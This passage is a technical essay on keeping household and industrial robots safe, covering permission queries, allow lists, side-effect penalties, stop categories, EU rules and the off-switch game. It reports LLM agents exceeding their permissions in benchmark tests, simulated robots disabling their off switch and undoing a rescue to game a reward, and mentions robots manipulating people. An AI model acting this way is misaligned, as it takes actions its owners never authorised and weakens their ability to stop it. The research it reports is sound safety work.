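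### Choosing what to ask

Suppose the robot may interrupt its owner only once, with a question about at most *k* features. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues give the example "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" for *k* = 2. The owner can allow the robot to move one box but not the other.

Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best safe plan after the robot asks question *q*, if *c* is the set of features the owner would let it change. The robot's regret for asking *q* instead of *q*′ is *u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*), which is how much better it would have done by asking *q*′. The maximum regret of *q* is the largest such difference over all other questions *q*′ and all possible sets *c*. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret query.

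For example, suppose the owner has already allowed the robot to open door 2, so it has a safe route around the boxes that takes 20 seconds. Crossing the carpet would take 10 seconds, moving box 1 would take 14 and moving box 2 would take 16. The robot may ask about two of these three options.

| Question | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after a better question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
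| Carpet and box 1 | Only box 2 is free | 20 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Carpet and box 2 | Only box 1 is free | 20 s | 14 s | 6 s |
| Boxes 1 and 2 | Only the carpet is free | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |

The robot should ask about the carpet and box 1, because it then loses at most four seconds if that is the wrong question. It can choose this question without estimating how likely the owner is to say yes. That is useful with a new owner, but would be wasteful with one who has refused for 20 years to let anybody walk on the carpet.

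Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulation on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each of which the owner might or might not mind getting dirty. The robot preferred carpets to bare floor, and one route without carpets was always available. Over 1,500 trials, the algorithm always found a minimax-regret query. An exhaustive search found equally good queries but became much slower as *k*, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. A faster greedy method, which adds features to the question one group at a time, did well for small *k* but fell behind as *k* grew, and the gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

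They also tried doors that the robot might have to close again after opening, a condition much like Weld and Etzioni's *restore*. When each method could ask about two things, the greedy method asked whether door 2 was locked and whether the robot had to close it afterwards, while the minimax-regret method asked about door 2 and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open saves very little.

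If the full calculation takes too long, the robot can use a rougher one. It may then ask a less useful question, but it will still change only features that it knows are free.

### Finding a safe plan or proving there is none

The minimax-regret method applies when the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has no safe plan. It could stay safe by standing still, but they also require it to reach its goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time, and tries to ask as few questions as possible, until it either finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists. If none exists, it can at least tell the owner that the job is impossible under her rules.

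Here the robot does need to estimate how likely the owner is to allow each change. Suppose the carpet in the building above were locked and there were no way around the boxes. The robot would then have two routes, both through door 2, and each would also require moving a different box. One of the paper's examples has this structure. Say there is a 50% chance that the robot may open the door and a 60% chance for each box.

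The robot needs fewer questions on average if it asks about the door first. The owner is more likely to agree to a request about a box, but if she refuses to let the robot open the door, the boxes no longer matter. Starting with the door takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for starting with a box.

The better order can also reverse. If the chances are 90% for the door and 10% for each box, there is probably no safe route, and the robot can usually prove this by asking about both boxes. Starting with a box then takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 for starting with the door.

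Zhang and colleagues turned this into two covering problems. The robot can rule out a route by finding one locked feature on it, so it proves that no safe plan exists by finding locked features that together cover every route. To prove that a safe plan exists, it looks at the smallest groups of features that would block every route if they were all locked, and finds a free feature in each group. In this example, the groups are door 2 alone, and boxes 1 and 2 together. With either of Zhang and colleagues' two shortcuts, the robot chooses its next question by how much progress that question should make on both problems.

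In 200 trials per setting on grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the robot asked nearly as few questions with either shortcut as with the optimum. Finding the best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, roughly a quarter of the time the simulated pan takes to ignite after the smoke alarm. The shortcuts were much faster. The better one also came closest to the ideal on a larger grid with 40 carpets, where the optimum was impractical to compute.

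Both papers assume that the owner and robot describe the world with the same features, and that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. They count the robot's questions but not the time it spends waiting for answers, during which a pan would keep heating.

### Learning the list from examples

An owner may not want to sort hundreds of features into groups. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed a method called whitelisting, in which a robot learns an allow list of changes by observing examples of acceptable ones. Each entry permits a change from one class of object to another, such as "egg → omelette", in that direction only. Permission to turn shards into a vase does not include permission to turn a vase into shards.

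The robot keeps an estimate of what each object is. Suppose it is 90% sure that something is a vase, drives into it, and is then only 10% sure. Its belief has shifted by 80 percentage points from "vase" to other classes, mostly "shards". If that change is not on the list, the robot is penalized in proportion to the shift. Since this is a penalty and not a strict constraint, a large enough reward could still make breaking the vase worthwhile.

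Turner tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5 × 5 squares, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal quickly and had no instruction to avoid breaking things. An ordinary learning program broke more than 80 vases in total. With whitelisting, the program completed every world without breaking anything at reasonable levels of sensor noise. At higher noise levels, it failed to reach the goal in at most about ten worlds. The robot could see everything that mattered and encountered only a few kinds of object, so the result supports the idea but does not show that it would work in a kitchen.

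Turner also suggested that a robot could notice when one missing entry was blocking many otherwise good plans and ask for permission to add it. Zhang and colleagues propose similar questions and prove which one is best under their criterion, while Turner only outlined the idea.

### Changes that the list cannot express

A list of object classes misses many changes. A robot using only the classes "hob", "pan" and "table" could turn on the gas without any penalty, because a hob belongs to the same class whether it is on or off. If the robot passed a strong magnet over a hard drive, it would erase the family photographs, but the drive would still look like a drive. It might also miss a vase breaking after the robot left the room, or treat the shards as a new object when it came back.

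Someone could add classes such as "lit hob" and "unlit hob", or use features as Zhang and colleagues do, but the list would then cover only the distinctions that somebody thought to make. Turner suggested representing each object as a point in a learned space where similar objects lie close together. The penalty for a change from *z*₁ to *z*₂ would be its distance from the nearest permitted change, which is the distance between the two changes' starting points plus the distance between their end points. This would avoid fixed classes, but an owner could hardly read or check such a list.

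The way the robot divides up the world may also change as it learns. Suppose its list does not permit turning a floor into loose tiles. After a software update, the robot might see the floor as 400 separate tiles, and moving one would no longer count as a change of class. The list would then no longer protect the floor, even though its entries had not changed. An owner would therefore want to test the list after every major update, as well as whenever she edits it.

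### Permitted changes in later tests

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that chooses both what to ask about and how to ask. The robot focuses on situations where an answer would teach it most about harmful side effects. In four simulated domains, it learned to reduce these side effects.

Researchers who test software agents now use explicit lists of permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a set of changes the user has authorised. Any other change, apart from a few bookkeeping entries, counts as a side effect. If a request is ambiguous, such as "forward Alice's email" when two emails match, the set is empty and the agent should ask before changing anything, which is the same rule as treating unknown features as locked.

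Eleven AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted all the tasks. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. On the ambiguous tasks, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite being instructed to ask. Excluding those tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved their goal included an unauthorised change. Including them raises the figure to 12.8%, but this overstates the problem because the ambiguous tasks had no goal and were automatically scored as successes.

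In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that each had a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's permissions. The more capable models exceeded their permissions more often, and the most capable did so at rates of 43% to 61%. Yet 86% of the tasks had at least one run that succeeded within the agent's permissions. Because the tasks were designed to include shortcuts, these rates probably do not reflect everyday use, but they suggest that an owner should not rely on a capable planner to respect an allow list without a gate to enforce it.

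For robots, the tests mostly measure physical damage. *RoboPRO* (2026) scores how much a robot arm changes objects that its task did not involve. *OopsieVerse* (2026) includes household tasks near water, electronics and heat. Most of these tasks have an easy solution that risks damage and a safer one that takes more care.

### Stopping other people's changes too

Turner's robot incurs a penalty for any unlisted change, whoever causes it, so it also has a reason to stop other people from changing things. If the owner's brother picks up an egg and "egg → broken egg" is not on the list, the robot could avoid a penalty by taking the egg away from him. Turner called this *clinginess*. In an extreme case, the robot might lock up all the crockery so that nobody could break it.

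Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call the same problem "interference" and test for it in a small simulation. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The robot has to reach a goal square and can take the sushi off the belt on the way without losing time. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With two of their penalties for departing from the starting state, the robot took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

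Zhang and colleagues' safety constraint would have a similar effect outside the static world they assumed, because it compares every feature with its initial value regardless of who changed it. If the carpet were locked and the brother walked across it in muddy boots, every later state would break the constraint. The robot would have to stop him or conclude that it had no safe plan.

One remedy is to charge the robot only for changes that would not have happened without it. The comparison is called an *inaction baseline*: the robot predicts what the world would be like if it did nothing, and pays only for differences from that. As Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe, most such methods give the robot a total reward of the form

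*R* = *R*(task) − *λ* · *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *d* measures how far the actual state *s* is from the baseline state *b*, and *λ* sets how much that distance matters. Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance by *relative reachability*, the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it carries a much larger penalty than moving the vase. Turner and two colleagues measure changes in how well the robot can achieve a range of other goals. *Low impact agency* (2023) shows that both are versions of the same general formula, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the robot for preserving its ability to do later tasks. None of these methods needs a list of permitted changes, but an owner has less direct control over what they protect.

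With an inaction baseline, the robot left the sushi alone, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline caused a problem in another test, where the robot earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so under several versions of the penalty, the robot took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on.

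Krakovna and colleagues avoided this with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, including the later effects of both. The robot is then penalized only once for a change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it. With this baseline, the robot left the vase off the belt under every penalty they tested.

The stepwise baseline also removes good reasons for undoing things. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. It may therefore leave the door open, much as Asimov's modified robot could drop a weight and then choose not to catch it.

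People's reactions to the robot also complicate the baseline. If the robot moves a vase and someone breaks it in response, the robot is penalised under a simple comparison with what would have happened had it done nothing. Turner looked for a calculation that would leave out other people's choices, but found that a robot could then avoid penalties by getting a person to do the damage. Preventing that requires defining manipulation, which Turner did not think could be done without value judgements.

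### Why an inaction baseline lets the pan burn

Suppose the robot's only task is the laundry, and it is penalized for damage to the kitchen. The owner has left the hob on, and the oil is smoking.

| Baseline | Cost to the robot if the kitchen burns | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen as it was at the start | High | It tries to stop the fire, but may also stop the brother from cooking |
| The robot does nothing from the start | None | It carries on with the laundry |
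| The robot does nothing at this step | None | It carries on with the laundry |

Under either inaction baseline, the robot has no reason to stop a fire it did not start. The kitchen would have burned without the robot, so the baseline already includes the burnt kitchen.

The robot may even be penalised for saving the kitchen. This happens if the penalty covers every difference from the baseline, because an intact kitchen is a large difference, but not if it covers only losses. Penalising only losses seems clearly better here, but Krakovna and colleagues found a drawback in another test. When the baseline was inaction from the start, robots with either of two such penalties disabled their own off switch, while those penalised for every difference did not.

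The owner could reward the robot for switching off the hob, and a large enough reward would make it do so. But if the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, and the robot is penalised for every difference from that baseline, it might then switch the hob back on, like the robot that returned the vase to the belt. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem.

Neither inaction baseline protects things that are about to burn anyway. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about a robot driving along a winding road. If doing nothing would cause a crash at any moment, the robot receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Likewise, the kitchen robot could smash the plates on its way to the hob without penalty.

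A better approach is probably to keep the baseline for ordinary side effects and separately list the few changes that the robot should prevent, whoever causes them. In a similar proposal, Weld and Etzioni call a robot *vigilant* if it stops people from harming themselves, and suggest adding a name to each constraint to show whose actions it covers: the robot's own, a particular person's or everyone's. The owner could then apply "the kitchen does not catch fire" to everyone and "the eggs stay whole" only to the robot.

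They had doubts about this because the robot does not know what other people are trying to do, users would probably find its vigilance extremely annoying, and it might neglect useful work to look for dangers it could prevent. These objections are weaker if the list contains only fire, flooding and gas leaks, and the robot relies mostly on an alarm to detect them. But the robot would still have to recognise when the brother is setting fire to a pan of brandy on purpose.

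An inaction baseline also requires a harmless way of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot often has one but a car on a highway does not, because doing nothing there probably leads to a crash. Engineers would have to design a safe default for the car, such as following the road, before they could measure the car's side effects against that default.

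## When stopping is safe and when it is not

Stopping is an action too, and it can do damage. If a robot freezes while ironing, the hot iron stays on the shirt. If it freezes in a doorway, it may trap somebody in the room. A designer who makes a robot stop whenever something unexpected happens has put "stop" on the allow list for every situation, and should check that entry as carefully as any other.

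Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, calls dangers like the iron "object interaction hazards". They arise when something the robot is handling affects something nearby. Ertle found that neither the research nor the safety standards of the time dealt with them. A standard that covers only the robot's own motion would class the ironing robot as safe once its arm was still.

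### Stopping a robot arm

How a robot stops depends largely on what happens to its power. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same categories in the American standard NFPA 79. Suppose an arm has to stop while carrying a 10-kilogram casting:

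| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on the arm and the casting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | The brakes stop the arm, which may leave its path; the casting drops if the gripper needs power to hold it |
| 1 | Stays on until the arm has stopped, then goes off | The arm slows down under control; the brakes and gripper must then hold the casting without power |
| 2 | Stays on | The motors hold the arm and casting in place for as long as the power and controls work |

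According to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, part of a robot arm's manual, each joint may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path, and the power goes off after one second or once the arm is still. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* also gives a delay of about one second for an ABB controller. An arm that slows steadily to a stop over one second travels another metre if it starts at 2 metres per second, and 12.5 centimetres if it starts at 250 millimetres per second.

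The main advantage of category 0 is that it needs very little to work. If the robot's controls have failed, a controlled stop may depend on the part that failed. But cutting the power does not always stop a machine at once, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a halt.

Category 2 holds the casting most gently, but wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary entry, rules it out for dangerous situations. The motors still have power, so a fault could make the arm move again while someone is reaching under it.

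Whether the casting falls also depends on the gripper. A gripper held shut by a spring keeps its grip without power, while a suction cup with an electric pump lets go once the vacuum leaks away. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires designers to ensure that nothing a machine is holding falls or flies off if the power fails.

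### Safe states and machines that must keep working

Some machines reach a safe state by themselves when something breaks. If a fixed arm loses power, its brakes engage and it stays where it is. Engineers call such a machine *fail-safe*.

Other machines, which engineers call *fail-operational*, have to keep working after a fault to stay safe. An aircraft that loses its engines still needs working controls to glide to a runway. A surgical robot might be holding a blood vessel closed when a fault occurs. If it lets go, the patient bleeds, and if it locks in place, the surgeon may be unable to move the instrument. A walking robot in the middle of a step needs its legs and balance control at least until its foot is down.

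Designers usually add spare parts, such as a second computer or battery, so that one fault does not disable the machine. The spare parts add weight and cost, and they make the machine harder to switch off, which is a drawback if the fault is in the software that decides what to do.

For automated vehicles, the corresponding term is *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Some risk remains, as the word "minimal" implies, and how much depends on where the vehicle stops. A car stopped on a hard shoulder is safer than one stopped in the fast lane. The definition covers only crashes, so it would not count the harm done by a robotaxi that stalls in front of a fire station and blocks the engines.

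### A fixed industrial arm

For an arm bolted to a factory floor, stopping is nearly always right. The arm cannot fall over, and a fence or sensors usually keep people away from it. The main danger is its own motion, which stopping ends. Stopping usually results in lost production and perhaps a half-welded car door.

Stopping is not always safe. If the arm has pinned a worker against a bench, locking its joints keeps the worker pinned. If it stops while lowering a basket into a fryer, the food stays in the hot oil until somebody lifts it out.

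The European Union's machinery law allows for such cases. Most machines must have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements or let a person trigger them, which could include backing the arm away from the worker or raising the basket. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for example because it would prevent the special measures the danger requires. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide separately that it is safe to continue.

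### A humanoid

A humanoid standing on two feet is constantly correcting its balance, so it can stand still only while its motors and controls are working. If the power goes off, its knees may fold. Brakes could lock the joints, but the robot would then topple like a pole.

A simple model shows how quickly. Treat the robot as a rigid pole that pivots at the ankles, with its weight concentrated at a height *L*. If it starts at rest with a small lean *θ*₀, its lean after time *t* is approximately

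*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ · cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*L*/*g*)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *L* = 0.9 metres, *τ* is about 0.3 seconds. A robot that is leaning by 2 degrees when its joints lock will be leaning by 30 degrees about one second later. A person standing next to it has roughly that long to get out of the way.

Each stop category has a drawback for a robot that must balance to stay upright. A category 0 stop drops the robot on whoever is beside it. A category 2 stop keeps it upright, but wenglor's entry rules out that category when there is danger, and the robot will fall anyway when the battery runs out. A category 1 stop is probably the best of the three if the power stays on long enough for the robot to kneel or sit down. That requires balance control that still works, and kneeling may be impossible on a staircase. The designer could also cut power to the arms and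 keep the legs balancing, which would help if the robot had grabbed somebody's wrist.

Existing safety standards do not address much of this problem. BSI, the British standards body, explains in the proposal for a new standard that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

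The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, described the work in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, who aim to publish the standard around May 2028. In June 2026, ISO, the international standards organisation, listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

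Even the finished standard will not cover household humanoids, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Yet a fall may be harder to make safe in a home than in a factory, because a home is likely to have more stairs, toddlers and pets.

### A drone that loses its link

A drone that loses its radio link cannot receive instructions from the pilot. The pilot therefore chooses a deadline fallback before take-off, typically to hover, land or return to the starting point.

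Hovering looks most like a pause. It makes sense if the link is likely to come back within seconds, for example after the drone has passed behind a building. But hovering uses up the battery the drone needs for its other options.

Suppose a drone is 2.4 kilometres from its starting point, flies at 10 metres per second and has ten minutes of battery left. The flight back takes four minutes and landing takes one, so the drone can hover for at most five minutes and still get home. If it flies back into a wind of 5 metres per second, the flight takes eight minutes and it can hover for only one. A drone set to hover for three minutes before returning, which is safe in still air, would run out of battery in this wind before it got home.

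Landing at once avoids this problem, but the drone comes down on whatever is below it, which could be a field, a lake or a motorway. Returning brings it back to a place the pilot has checked, but the drone must be able to determine its position and have a clear path. Drones often climb before returning so that they clear trees and buildings, but a drone that did this while inspecting the underside of a bridge would hit the bridge.

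No single choice is best for every flight. A pilot might choose "return" when flying over a town and "land" when flying over an empty field surrounded by cranes. A more capable drone could hover briefly, then return if the battery allows and otherwise land at the nearest spot that looks clear. The drone reaches a safe state only when it is on the ground, away from people and traffic.

### Stop and supervision duties in EU law

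The European Union's machinery law applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It excludes cars and most aircraft, which other laws cover. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so it may not apply to every home robot.

Machines under remote control must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, or a safety-related part develops a fault. They must also stop if they detect no validation signal within a set time. By contrast, the home robot that announces it will switch off the hob in 30 seconds goes ahead if nobody responds. Stopping is the better guess for most machines, but the law also requires that a lost connection not lead to a dangerous situation, and for some machines stopping could itself create one.

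A machine that travels and works without an operator constantly involved counts as *autonomous mobile machinery*. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function, through which a person at a distance receives information and can give limited orders. The requirements are strict:

- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- The supervisor may do so only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and while its protective devices are working.
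- The machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.
- The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

This amounts to a short allow list for the supervisor. If a warehouse robot with a fire extinguisher reports a smouldering pallet, its supervisor can move the robot out of the way but cannot use the supervisory function to order it to put out the fire.

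A robot may not be free to fight a fire on its own. If a machine's behaviour can change through learning and it is designed to work at varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. A maker who wants such a robot to fight fires would therefore have to include firefighting in its defined task and assess the risks beforehand. This seems sensible for extinguishers, since a robot that improvises with one could hurt somebody. But it also prevents the robot from helping in ways its maker did not foresee.

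The EU's AI Act has a separate stop requirement for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this requirement and removed machinery from its direct reach. The dates are now:

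| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Stop and supervision duties in the machinery law | 20 January 2027 |
| Article 14, for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in products under certain other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Matching rules for high-risk AI in machinery, which the Commission must add to the machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

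Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this temporarily leaves the makers of such machines without equivalent binding rules for AI. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. The objection is fair until August 2028, but Article 14 will not apply to comparable products before then either. Machinery will be less well regulated than those products mainly if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules.

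A system can "halt in a safe state" only if such a state exists. Software that only sorts documents usually has one, because stopping it does no physical damage. For a drone in the air, the stop button would have to start a landing, which the words "similar procedure" seem to allow. The surgical robot holding a blood vessel closed may have no safe way to stop until a surgeon has taken over. Article 14 allows some flexibility, because it requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate" and lets overseers intervene as well as interrupt. But it does not specify what the button should do when every way of stopping causes harm.

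### When a pause is a sound default

A robot should pause by default only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A safe state exists.
2. The robot can reach it from its present position, using the parts that still work.
3. The surroundings do not get worse while the robot stays there.

| Situation | Does a safe state exist? | Can the robot reach it? | Do the surroundings stay as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
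| Fixed arm welding a car door | Yes, stopped with the brakes on | Yes | Nearly always |
| Humanoid carrying a box downstairs | Yes, sitting or standing on a landing | Only if its balance control works | Usually |
| Drone over a lake without a link | Yes, on clear ground | Only if the battery lasts to the shore | Usually, unless the wind rises |
| Surgical robot holding a vessel closed | Not until a surgeon takes over | No | No |
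| Laundry robot near a smoking pan | Yes, standing still away from the hob | Yes | No |

During design, the maker can check whether each task has a safe state. The robot's ability to reach that state may change from one second to the next, so the robot has to keep checking and stop while it can still get there. For example, a drone over a lake should turn back before its battery is too low to reach the shore, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

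The surroundings are harder for a maker to check, because the same robot may work in a bare corridor or next to a gas hob. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends that a robot's mission definition include the hazards likely where it works. A home robot's owner would have to supply much of this information, and could start by listing whatever in the house can burn, flood or leak.

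The laundry robot meets the first two conditions but not the third, so a maker who tested only the robot would wrongly approve stopping as its default.

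## What a human answer is worth and what waiting costs

The laundry robot cannot make the kitchen safe by standing still, but it can phone its owner. The call is worth making only if her answer could improve the robot's decision. How long the robot should let the phone ring also depends on how quickly she usually answers and how fast the danger from the pan is growing.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that can disable its own off switch has a reason to leave the switch alone. The robot has thought of an action but does not know how good it would be for the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The model also gives the value of asking, because waiting for a person who may say no amounts to asking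 her permission.

Suppose the only remedy the robot has found for the smoking pan is to carry it out to the garden. If the pan is half full, this works and is worth +10. If the pan is full to the brim, the robot spills hot oil over the lit burner, which is worth −40. If the robot does nothing, the pan burns, which is worth −20 in either case. The camera shows the pan only from the side, and the robot puts the chance that it is half full at 70%. The owner knows how full it is because she filled it. These numbers, and the reply rates and costs below, are made up for illustration.

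- If the robot acts alone, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. This is bad, but better than −20.
- If the owner answers correctly, the robot carries out a half-full pan and leaves a full one. The average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Her answer is therefore worth *G* = 1 − (−5) = 6. All of this value comes from the 30% of cases in which she says no, because when she says yes, the robot does what it would have done without her.

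The general formula in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the same result. Let *U* be the value of acting compared with doing nothing, which here is +30 or −20. Then

*G* = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) } = min{21, 6} = 6

Asking gains 21 over doing nothing and 6 over acting alone. The answer is worth 6, because without it the robot would act alone, which is the better of the other two options. If the person always decides correctly and the answer is free and immediate, the robot never loses by asking. It gains nothing if it is already certain whether the action is good.

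Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against making robots very unsure of themselves, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful.

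The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. A kitchen robot could raise its camera and look into the pan, which might take five seconds. If that gave the robot all the information it needed, the owner's answer would be worth nothing.

### How long to wait

The off-switch game has no clock, but adding one is simple. Suppose answers arrive at random at a rate of *r* per minute, and that after *t* minutes each further minute of delay costs *c*(*t*). Over a short time d*t*, waiting brings an answer with probability *r* d*t*, so it gains *rG* d*t* on average and costs *c*(*t*) d*t*. If the cost only rises, the robot should wait as long as

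*c*(*t*) < *r* · *G*

and then carry out its deadline fallback, which here means taking the pan to the garden.

Suppose the harm per minute of delay is *c*(*t*) = *t*, so it starts at zero and grows steadily. If the owner takes two minutes to answer on average, *r* is 0.5 and *rG* is 3, so the robot should wait three minutes. If its questions go to a call centre whose operators are swamped, as happened to a robotaxi company in San Francisco, *r* might fall to 0.05. Then *rG* is 0.3, and the robot should wait only 18 seconds.

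With *r* = 0.5, different limits on the wait give these results:

| Longest wait | Chance of an answer in time | Average gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 39% | 2.0 |
| 3 minutes | 78% | 2.9 |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 2.1 |
| No limit | 100% | 2.0 |

Even the best limit gains less than half of *G*, because the pan keeps getting worse while the robot waits for a reply. The exact limit matters little, since limits of two and four minutes would gain 2.7 and 2.8. Noticing that replies have slowed matters much more. If the robot still waited up to three minutes when *r* had fallen to 0.05, it would do 3.2 points worse than if it had never asked. The best wait at that *r* is 18 seconds, which gains only about 0.04 and is probably not worth interrupting a busy operator.

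A deadline makes no sense if both *r* and *c* are constant. After ten minutes of silence, the robot is then in exactly the same position as when it started: the expected wait is as long as before and the next minute costs as much. Allowing a wait of up to *T* minutes gains

(*G* − *c*/*r*) · (1 − e^(−*rT*))

which either keeps growing with *T* or keeps getting worse. With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the robot should wait without limit, and with *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.05, it should not wait at all.

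A deadline therefore needs a rising cost or a falling reply rate. The estimated reply rate usually falls as the robot waits, because silence suggests that the owner can't answer. Suppose the owner is equally likely to be near her phone, where she answers at a rate of one per minute, or in the swimming pool, where she doesn't answer. The robot's estimate of *r* starts at 0.5. After three minutes without an answer, the chance that she is near her phone has dropped below 5%, and *r* has dropped with it. Even with a constant cost of 1 per minute, the robot should give up after about 97 seconds.

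With a real pan, the harm from waiting jumps when the pan ignites. The simulated pan in the kitchen tests ignited 170 seconds after the alarm, ten seconds before the three-minute limit. If the robot needs 20 seconds to act, it has to start within 150 seconds of the alarm, however quickly its owner usually answers.

The choice of fallback also affects how long the robot should wait. If the owner has told it to do nothing when she does not answer, her answer is worth 21 instead of 6, because without it the robot leaves the pan burning. Under the same rule, the robot should then wait ten and a half minutes. A passive fallback makes the robot depend on her for longer, which is unfortunate if she chose it because she is hard to reach.

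### What a list changes

Suppose the owner's lists forbid the robot from moving hot pans but allow it to switch off the hob. If it switches off the hob under a half-full pan, the pan cools quickly and the result is +6. A full pan stays hot longer and fills the kitchen with smoke, and the result is −10.

| Action | Half-full pan (70%) | Full pan (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the pan out | +10 | −40 | −5 |
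| Switch off the hob | +6 | −10 | 1.2 |
| Do nothing | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Switching off the hob is better than doing nothing in both cases. The owner would say yes whatever she knows about the pan, so *G* is 0 and the robot should act at once. The list cuts the right waiting time from three minutes to zero. The average result, 1.2, is slightly better than the robot could get by proposing to carry the pan out, even if it received a perfect answer instantly.

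But a robot that could take either action and knew how full the pan was would average 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the list loses 2.8 points that a perfect answer could have gained. With *r* = 0.5, that would justify waiting up to 84 seconds. Often the robot can avoid the choice by switching off the hob first and then asking whether to do anything more, since delay does much less harm once the burner is off.

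An entry on the allow list is, in effect, an answer the owner gave in advance, without seeing the particular emergency. Deciding in advance loses nothing if the action is better than doing nothing in every case the robot might face, so such actions are the best candidates for an allow list.

The hob is a less clear case if her brother might be cooking. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he is, in which case switching off the hob would spoil his dinner, a loss of 2, and leaving it on would do no harm. Asking is now worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which with *r* = 0.5 justifies a wait of 12 seconds. That is long enough for the robot to call out "is anyone cooking?" but not to leave a message and wait for a reply.

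### Passing a decision back and forth

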